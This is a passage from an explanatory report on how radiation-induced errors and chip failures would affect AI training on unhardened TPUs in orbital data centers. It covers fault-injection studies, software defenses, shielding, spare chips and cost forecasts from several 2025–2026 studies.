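Altenbernd and colleagues injected about 100 faults, each lasting one to five steps, into each training run of 10,000 steps. The models ended up no better than fault-free models trained for 3,000 to 4,000 fewer steps, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. These faults were more harmful than those radiation would normally cause, because the researchers targeted the most sensitive calculations and high exponent bits.

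Xia and colleagues corrupted values in different parts of two small models, then compared the immediate jump in the loss with the difference that remained at the end of training. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model draws on, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest lasting difference of any errors in the prediction stage. Errors in most other parts of that stage caused bigger jumps that faded. An operator who watched only for jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the most harmful errors.

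Researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time, probably far more than one proton would. In a later test on a model with a billion weights, corrupting ten values at almost every step raised the final loss by only 0.017, while corrupting 100,000 made training break down.

### Silent corruption in data centers

Researchers can use defective chips to study errors that nobody introduced deliberately. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The errors in the worst training step on any machine were about 5 percent of the size of the gradient.

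When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss stayed similar on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually drifted apart. The loss spiked on some faulty machines when they trained finished models further, and in some cases the errors ruined the model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study of faulty hardware, finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

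Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in practice at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, they report 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training. Only three caused a visible training failure. All 18 were reproducible on the same GPUs, so the researchers attribute them to permanent defects, not cosmic rays.

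ByteDance's software detected one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At Google's calculated dose, a TPU in orbit would have a silent corruption about every 1,000 hours, roughly 2,000 times as often. The comparison is rough because one incident can involve many wrong values, and the software checked only a sample of some calculations.

Errors from radiation also need a different remedy than errors from defective chips. A data center can find and remove a defective chip, though this is difficult. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and that engineers had to replay the exact training data that had exposed the fault. In orbit, radiation causes occasional errors in every healthy chip, so removing chips would not help, and software has to catch each error separately. But radiation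 almost never causes an error in the same calculation twice, so repeating the calculation on the same chip should give the right answer.

### A training run on 2,592 TPUs

Suppose each satellite in Google's 81-satellite example carried 32 TPUs, for a total of 2,592. At 150 rad a year each, the chips would together absorb 388,800 rad a year. Dividing that by the dose per event in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' beam tests gives the number of errors per year in the cluster. The table assumes one host computer for every eight TPUs, as in Google's data centers.

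| Event | Average interval | Events in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption | 23 minutes | 1,750 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 1 hour | 680 |
| Host interrupt | 38 hours | 18 |
| TPU crash | 4.7 days | 6 |

Errors would be more frequent in the South Atlantic Anomaly, which all the satellites would enter together because they fly within a kilometer of the central one. If the dose rate there were eight times the average, the cluster would have a silent corruption about every three minutes during the crossing. Pausing training during crossings would avoid many errors but waste computing time.

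Any of these events except silent corruption could stop the whole run, because the other chips have to wait for the missing gradient. Together they would occur about every 57 minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Radiation alone would interrupt the orbital cluster about 18 times as often per chip.

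The effect of the silent errors is harder to predict. If each training step took 10 seconds, about one step in 140 would contain a silent corruption. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, one fault every 100 steps raised the loss slightly, and one every 1,000 had no measurable effect. If every silent corruption set training back 30 to 40 steps, as in their longer runs, the cluster would lose roughly a quarter of its progress. This estimate is pessimistic because many random errors would hit harmless bits or become negligible after averaging.

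An unprotected four-week run might therefore finish with a usable model, but nobody could tell from the loss alone how much the errors had harmed it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the errors' effect on training for further study.

### Scrubbing and checkpoints

Memory scrubbing means reading through the whole memory at regular intervals so that the error-correcting code can repair single flips before a second one lands in the same group of bits. Scrubbing Trillium's HBM every minute would take only about 0.03 percent of the memory's available reading time. But scrubbing can't repair wrong calculations or prevent a single proton from flipping several neighboring bits at once, which probably caused most of the uncorrectable errors in Google's proton beam test.

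The software can also compare stored weights with a clean copy and reload any that have changed. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) describes how to find the damaged part of a model without a clean copy, by disturbing different parts and observing how the loss changes. A satellite that can reliably store a clean copy would have less need for this method. An independent check of the memory is worthwhile because Lei and colleagues found one case in which a single bit of a number in a GPU's HBM changed and the error-correcting code did not report the error.

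A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume training. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

τ = √(2CM)

With an average of 57 minutes between interruptions and 30 seconds to save a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is about seven and a half minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then take about 13 percent of the cluster's time. Restarts of five minutes each would add another 9 percent. Cutting the saving time to one second would reduce the 13 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system fast enough to save a checkpoint at every step.

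*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats such overhead as a direct loss of useful computing, which raises the cost of each year of computing a satellite delivers.

Checkpoints do not protect against silent errors, because the software saves the corrupted weights in them. If engineers noticed a problem after four hours, the cluster would already have had about ten silent corruptions, and repeating those hours would produce about ten more. A rollback is useful only if the software detects the error within a step or two.

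### Checksums, repeated work and output checks

A checksum can test a matrix product by comparing column totals, but it is less reliable in bfloat16 because rounding can hide an error. Suppose a checksum adds 4,096 results, each between 1 and 2. Rounding changes each result by about 0.002 on average, and these changes typically add up to about 0.14. A fault that changed one result by 0.1 could not be distinguished from rounding error.

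Lei and colleagues solved this by adding up the results inside the chip before the GPU rounds them, while they are still more precise 32-bit numbers. Checksums of the rounded results detected faults equally well only when the faults were about 10,000 times as large. But many companies multiply matrices with a chip vendor's closed software, which they can't modify. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) therefore proposes finding and repairing errors after the multiplication.

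Whole-number arithmetic avoids the rounding problem. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes checksums that locate the wrong values in a whole-number product and correct them before the next layer uses them. If the checks give conflicting locations or sizes for the error, the software repeats the multiplication.

The most thorough defense is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and take the majority result, which at least doubles or triples the computing. *ReaLM* (2025) rates duplicate circuits high for detecting faults but low for efficiency. Repeating only the most vulnerable work takes less computing. Huang and colleagues generate the first piece of an answer twice, because an error there can cause errors in everything after it. Xia and colleagues repeat the calculation of queries and keys, whose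 errors are hard to detect later.

Training software often repeats some calculations anyway to save memory. Lei and colleagues compared a short fingerprint of the original result with one of the repeated result, and caught 12 of their 18 incidents this way.

Google already uses selective repetition when it trains its Gemini models on TPUs. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the software immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to find the source. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about one in 6,700 of all steps. In the orbital example, corrupted steps would be about 50 times as common. Repeating them all would still take less than 1 percent of the computing time, so the main difficulty is detecting them.

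Output checks test for implausible results, such as a sudden jump in the size of the gradient or of the weight changes. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated a training step whenever they saw a jump, which brought the final loss back to its fault-free level. Xia and colleagues make errors less harmful by multiplying all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and dividing by the same factor afterward. A gradient of 0.0001 temporarily becomes about 3.3, which has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the value tiny instead of enormous.

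| Defense | Study | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on selected products in inference | Huang and colleagues | About 31% of the cost of checking every product | Prevents 80–90% of the accuracy loss |
| Generating the start of an answer twice | Huang and colleagues | 3.4% longer wait for the answer to begin | Detects 82% of harmful faults |
| Checksums and fingerprints in training | Lei and colleagues | 0.86% when sampling, up to 2.6% in full | Detects 8 of 8 known faulty GPUs |
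| Output checks and repeated steps in training | Altenbernd and colleagues | About 1% | Restores the fault-free loss |
| Repeated queries and keys, output checks and scaled gradients | Xia and colleagues | 1.7% and 6.8% on two models | Keeps the final loss within 0.001 of the fault-free level |

The results depend partly on which faults each team chose. When Xia and colleagues tried the output check from Altenbernd's study in their setup, it slowed training by 11 to 12 percent and removed only about 40 percent of the damage from small errors. Their own output check, used alone, detected 35 percent of errors affecting ten values in one model and 15 percent in the other.

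Few of these defenses have been tested under real radiation. The HBM's error-correcting code was active during Google's proton beam tests, and the neutron tests of Nvidia's V100 used three copies of the data with a majority vote. The studies in the table used injected faults or defective chips on the ground, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report no beam test of checksums or repeated steps. Such a test would be quick, because even Google's weakest beam would cause a silent corruption in a Trillium chip about every nine minutes, or about 170 in a day.

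## Engineering and cost estimates for unhardened chips in space

Software can catch many of the errors that radiation causes in an AI chip, but it can't restore a chip that has failed permanently. Anyone planning an orbital data center therefore also has to decide how much to spend on hardened chips, shielding and spares.

### Hardened, unhardened and mixed designs

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an AI accelerator for satellites, notes that redundant circuits are one reason hardened chips are slow. A chip that does every calculation in three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result does at most a third of the work its silicon could otherwise do.

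Hardened chips also use older manufacturing processes. According to van Berkel, SpaceX's Starlink satellites use hardened versions of a microcontroller made with an 18-nanometer process and an AMD chip made with a 7-nanometer one. The newest AI chips are made with a 3-nanometer process.

An older chip does less work per watt, and in orbit every watt needs solar panels to supply it and radiators to shed the heat. *Orbital Data Centers* gives an example where computing per watt improves by 20 percent a year. At that pace, a chip six years behind would do about 30 percent as much work per watt as a new one, so the same job would need more than three times the panels and radiators. Forethought assumes much faster progress, which would widen the gap.

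According to *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026), NASA wants its next hardened processor to have at least 100 times the capacity of current spacecraft computers. The hardened RAD750 in the Perseverance rover executes a few hundred million instructions a second, so a hundredfold gain would mean tens of billions. One instruction can include several operations, but the new processor would still be far slower than Trillium, which performs 918 trillion operations a second.

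Van Berkel concludes that hardening is not an option for affordable AI computing in orbit. Li and colleagues instead ask which functions need hardened parts and which can run on commercial accelerators, with other safeguards to contain the accelerators' faults.

Ingenuity combined hardened and commercial chips, and so does Perseverance, which uses a commercial Snapdragon 801 alongside its hardened main computer to work out its position. *Combining Fault Tolerance Techniques and COTS SoC Accelerators for Payload Processing* (2025) describes a design in which a radiation-tolerant microcontroller supervises commercial accelerators, while a separate chip compares and votes on their results. A mixed design would suit a TPU satellite because the host computer in Google's beam tests crashed more than 20 times as often as the TPU, and a small hardened controller could restart both.

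*From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) points out that protection in software also lets an operator check safety-critical results strictly and accept more errors in background work, whereas hardening slows down every task equally. If a hardened chip does 30 percent as much work per watt as an unhardened one, an operator could use the most demanding software check, running every calculation three times, on the unhardened chip and still get slightly more done per watt. Errors alone are therefore a weak reason to harden a TPU, though frequent permanent failures would be a better one.

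### The mass and cost of shielding

Aluminum has a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimeter, so a 10-millimeter sheet weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a current launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, while Forethought uses about $1,500. The table shows the cost of launching one square meter of shielding, or a closed box measuring 50 by 50 by 10 centimeters that might hold four TPUs, at both prices and at the $200 per kilogram that Google hopes for.

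| Launch price | One square meter (27 kg) | Box for four TPUs (19 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 per kg | $97,000 | $68,000 |
| $1,500 per kg | $40,500 | $28,000 |
| $200 per kg | $5,400 | $3,800 |

If the four TPUs used 500 watts each, the box would add 9.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. That is substantial compared with the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt that *Orbital Data Centers* estimates for a complete large satellite. Larger satellites need less shielding per chip because a box's volume grows faster than its surface.

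Forethought estimates that an aluminum shell 20 millimeters thick would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram, compared with $9 million for the chips inside. At that rate, $200,000 would launch 400 kilograms of aluminum, enough to cover 7.4 square meters. At Forethought's hardware prices, $9 million buys about 350 kilowatts of computing, or roughly three data-center racks. Three racks side by side have a surface area of about 17 square meters, so the launch estimate looks too low by a factor of two or more. A shell large enough to cover them would still weigh less than 3 kilograms per kilowatt.

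Shielding thickness matters most for the HBM. *Orbital Data Centers* cites a dose of about 5 krad in five years behind 3.5 millimeters of aluminum in a sun-synchronous orbit at 600 kilometers. That is more than twice the dose at which Trillium's HBM first showed irregularities, while Google's estimate for 10 millimeters is well below that threshold. The extra 6.5 millimeters would cost about $3,500 per square meter to launch at $200 per kilogram. Adding more aluminum beyond 10 millimeters brings much less benefit.

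*Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) suggests spot shielding, which covers only vulnerable parts such as voltage regulators. A metal block that absorbs the chips' heat during a burst could also stop radiation from the side it covers.

### Spares and failure rates

The number of spare chips a satellite needs depends on the yearly failure rate. If 5 percent of the working chips fail each year, 77 percent (0.95⁵) still work after five years.

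| Yearly failure rate | Working after five years | Average over five years | Chips launched per 100 still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 116 |
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 129 |
| 6% | 73% | 86% | 136 |
| 9% | 62% | 80% | 160 |
| 10% | 59% | 78% | 169 |

Failure rates on Earth fall within this range. *To Boldly Go*, a cost study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), reports that 3 to 6 percent of the GPUs in a cluster need human attention each year. Forethought derives 9 percent from a Meta training run that had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s.

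Meta counted unexpected interruptions to training, some of which ended with a restart, so neither figure is a count of dead chips. But a loose cable that a technician could fix in minutes on the ground would be a permanent fault in orbit. Radiation, launch damage and repeated heating would cause additional failures, while the absence of dust and humidity might prevent a few.

To account for chips failing at 9 percent a year, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, because 38 percent of them would be dead after five years. The right allowance depends on what the operator needs. An operator would have to launch about 25 percent more capacity to match the five-year computing total of a data center that replaces its dead chips, or 60 percent more to still have full capacity on the last day.

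*Orbital Data Centers* expresses the same loss as a penalty on the cost of each year of computing:

Π = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the failure rate per year and T is the mission length in years. Over five years, a rate of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.27, so computing costs 27 percent more than it would if nothing failed. A rate of 0.2 gives 1.58. If new chips on Earth also do 20 percent more work per watt each year, the penalty at the lower failure rate rises from 1.27 to 1.93, so falling behind newer chips can add more to an operator's costs than chip failures do.

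Spare chips are worth carrying when the satellite is expensive relative to the chips. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a 30-kilowatt orbital cluster in 2026 would cost $4.1 million, with about $1 million for the computers and $3.1 million for the satellite and its launch. At those prices, it makes sense to carry extra chips and switch them on as others fail, so that the panels and radiators stay in use. In Forethought's scenario with launches at $100 per kilogram, the computers account for $25.6 billion of a $35 billion gigawatt data center. An operator would then do better to use every chip from the start and let some panels go idle as chips fail.

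Suncatcher's prototype already has spares in this sense, because it runs only one of its four TPUs at a time. If each chip independently had a 59 percent chance of lasting five years, the chance that at least one would last that long would be 97 percent. Spares don't protect against faults in parts that all the chips share, such as the host computer or the main power supply.

### How the flight could change the design

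If the error rate is higher than the beam tests predict, the main effect would be that more computing time goes to checks and repeated calculations. Thicker shielding would help only if the satellite's present shielding is thin.

Early wear in the HBM would be more serious, because a TPU can't work without its HBM. Thicker shielding is the obvious remedy if accumulated dose is the cause. A lower orbit would also help. Forethought estimates that the yearly dose behind 10 millimeters of aluminum is about 50 rad at 400 kilometers and 150 rad at 550. But air drag is stronger at the lower altitude, so the satellite would need more propellant to stay up. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* cites Google's HBM results as a reason to design custom chips that rely on SRAM instead. But most of the silent errors during beam testing came from the logic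 and the on-chip SRAM, and a chip has room for far less SRAM than the 32 gigabytes of HBM that Trillium uses.

Shielding does little to prevent latch-up, because the cosmic rays most likely to cause it pass through. If a latch-up destroyed a power converter, Google could switch to a hardened converter and keep the TPU. If the latch-up occurred in the TPU itself, Google would need circuits that cut the power to small sections of the chip, a different manufacturing process or many more spares. If latch-up destroyed half of all chips in five years, on top of ordinary failures of 5 percent a year, only 39 percent would be left. Losing one of four chips would be consistent with a yearly rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent, so Google would have to test more chips with heavy ions before redesigning anything.

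A larger radiator, a slower clock or more space between chips can fix overheating. On the Chinese satellite BUPT-1, Li and colleagues found that one commercial accelerator could run at full load for about nine hours before the surface it shared with a second one reached the 30 °C limit. With both running, the surface reached the limit in about 40 minutes, and the satellite had shut both down within two hours. The researchers observed no radiation errors in several months and recommend working on heat and energy first. Their accelerators were much smaller than a TPU, and their orbit, at 490 kilometers, was lower than the one Google plans.

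A year without failures would justify flying more chips, but not thinner shielding or fewer spares, because four TPUs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Google eventually wants satellites with dozens of TPUs each. If one carried at least 29 TPUs and none failed in a year, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the yearly failure rate was below 10 percent.

### Launch prices, radiators and links

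Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the price of a launch could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. They calculate that SpaceX's price has dropped by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. When SpaceX introduced its Falcon Heavy rocket, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and the company had launched 400 tonnes. At the same rate of decline, the price would reach $200 after almost ten doublings, which means launching about 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, with 200 tonnes on each, or an average of 180 flights a year for ten years.

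The number of flights required depends heavily on the rate of decline. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtain rates of 18 to 24 percent from different choices of data. With the same starting point, a 24 percent rate would require about 500 flights and an 18 percent rate about 4,300.

Forethought reported in May 2026 that US regulators allowed at most 145 Starship launches a year, fewer than Google's average. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had reused a booster but never the upper stage. European launches are unlikely to be cheaper. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives a target of €280 per kilogram for a future European rocket and estimates that a complete orbital data center would need more than 100 launches.

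Google's founding paper compares only the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity on the ground. It does not claim that running data centers in orbit would be cheaper than running them on Earth, though Harper notes in *The $200/kg Threshold* that people sometimes cite Google's $200-per-kilogram figure as proof of this. At that price, launching a Starlink satellite would cost $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power, while US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. But a Starlink satellite weighs only about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt given in *Orbital Data Centers*, the yearly launch cost would be $1,360 to $2,360 per kilowatt. Neither estimate includes the cost of building the satellite.

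*Orbital Data Centers* includes that cost. To compete with the buildings, power equipment and cooling of a data center on Earth, a satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. With launches at $200 per kilogram, that leaves $50 to $800 for construction, far less than most satellites cost to build.

Radiators account for 12.5 of those kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought expects only 3 to 6, based on thin carbon-fiber panels that nobody has flown at this scale. Radiators as heavy as those on the International Space Station would weigh 77 kilograms per kilowatt, which would rule out a competitive design.

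Links between satellites limit what the chips can do together. Van Berkel modeled 8,000 satellites connected by lasers that each carry 100 gigabits a second, and found that training a very large model would cost at least 100 times as much as on Earth. Google hopes for links of about 10 terabits a second, a hundred times faster than those Van Berkel modeled, and has sent 0.8 terabits a second each way in a laboratory test. Van Berkel considers inference much more promising, because a single satellite could answer each request on its own.

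### Forecasts of when orbit could compete

Beals told NPR that computing in orbit is unlikely to become cheaper than on Earth within five years. That fits Google's forecast that launch prices won't fall to the $200 threshold until the mid-2030s.

SpaceX expects to start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028. This is consistent with Beals, because a company can launch satellites before they are economical. Forethought suggests that SpaceX might do so at a loss to secure the market while it has the only cheap heavy rocket. Van Berkel quotes a filing with US regulators in which SpaceX warns that the timeline for its larger goal, launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year, "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

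Brandon Lucia told NPR that upkeep in orbit would be 10 times, perhaps even 100 times, as costly and complex as on the ground. That is plausible for repairs, but Google plans to avoid repairs by launching spares. The cost of failures then depends mostly on how many chips fail and how much each one costs to replace.

Cost studies from 2026 reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which draws on a study funded by the European Space Agency, finds orbital data centers technically feasible but not yet competitive. The table adds forecasts from three studies, including one by the consultancy BCG.

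| Study | Cost in orbit compared with Earth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | Over 4 times in 2026, equal around 2040 | Engineers largely solve radiation and reliability problems by 2040 |
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times today, 1.5 to 1.8 times in five to ten years | Launch costs fall by 67% and satellites become 50% lighter |
| Forethought | Equal at about $100 per kilogram, possibly within three to five years | Each Starship flies about ten times |

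Chip failures account for only a small part of today's cost gap between orbit and Earth. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of a GPU at $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on Earth. Allowing for radiation and failed chips raises these figures to $10.91 and $2.49. Even if chips in orbit never failed or paused, running a GPU there would cost about 3.5 times as much as on Earth.

BCG's forecast depends more on reliability. Its figure of 1.8 times assumes that 30 percent of satellites fail, and its figure of 1.5 times assumes 10 percent. With a fully reusable Starship, larger satellites and a 5 percent failure rate, orbit would cost 1.1 times as much. BCG also writes that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days in low orbit. If that is meant as a general rule for commercial chips, it conflicts with the flight record, which includes a small Nvidia computer that still worked after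 a year. At Google's calculated dose rate, a shielded TPU would absorb about 20 rad in 50 days, a hundredth of the dose at which its HBM first showed problems. The 30-to-50-day claim probably does not affect BCG's cost figures, which assume that engineers have solved the technical problems.

Forethought's result is the most sensitive to how long the chips last. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that a gigawatt data center in orbit would cost $35.0 billion over five years, compared with $36.8 billion to $37.6 billion for the two cheapest options on Earth. The estimate includes the cost of panels and radiators left idle when chips fail in orbit, but not the cost of the failed chips, because a data center on Earth would have to replace those too. This assumes that chips fail equally often in both places. If 14 percent failed each year in orbit instead of 9 percent,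 an operator would need about 13 percent more chips for the same total computing. The extra chips would cost roughly $3.5 billion, more than the entire saving. A one-year test of four TPUs is too small to distinguish a 9 percent failure rate from a 14 percent one.
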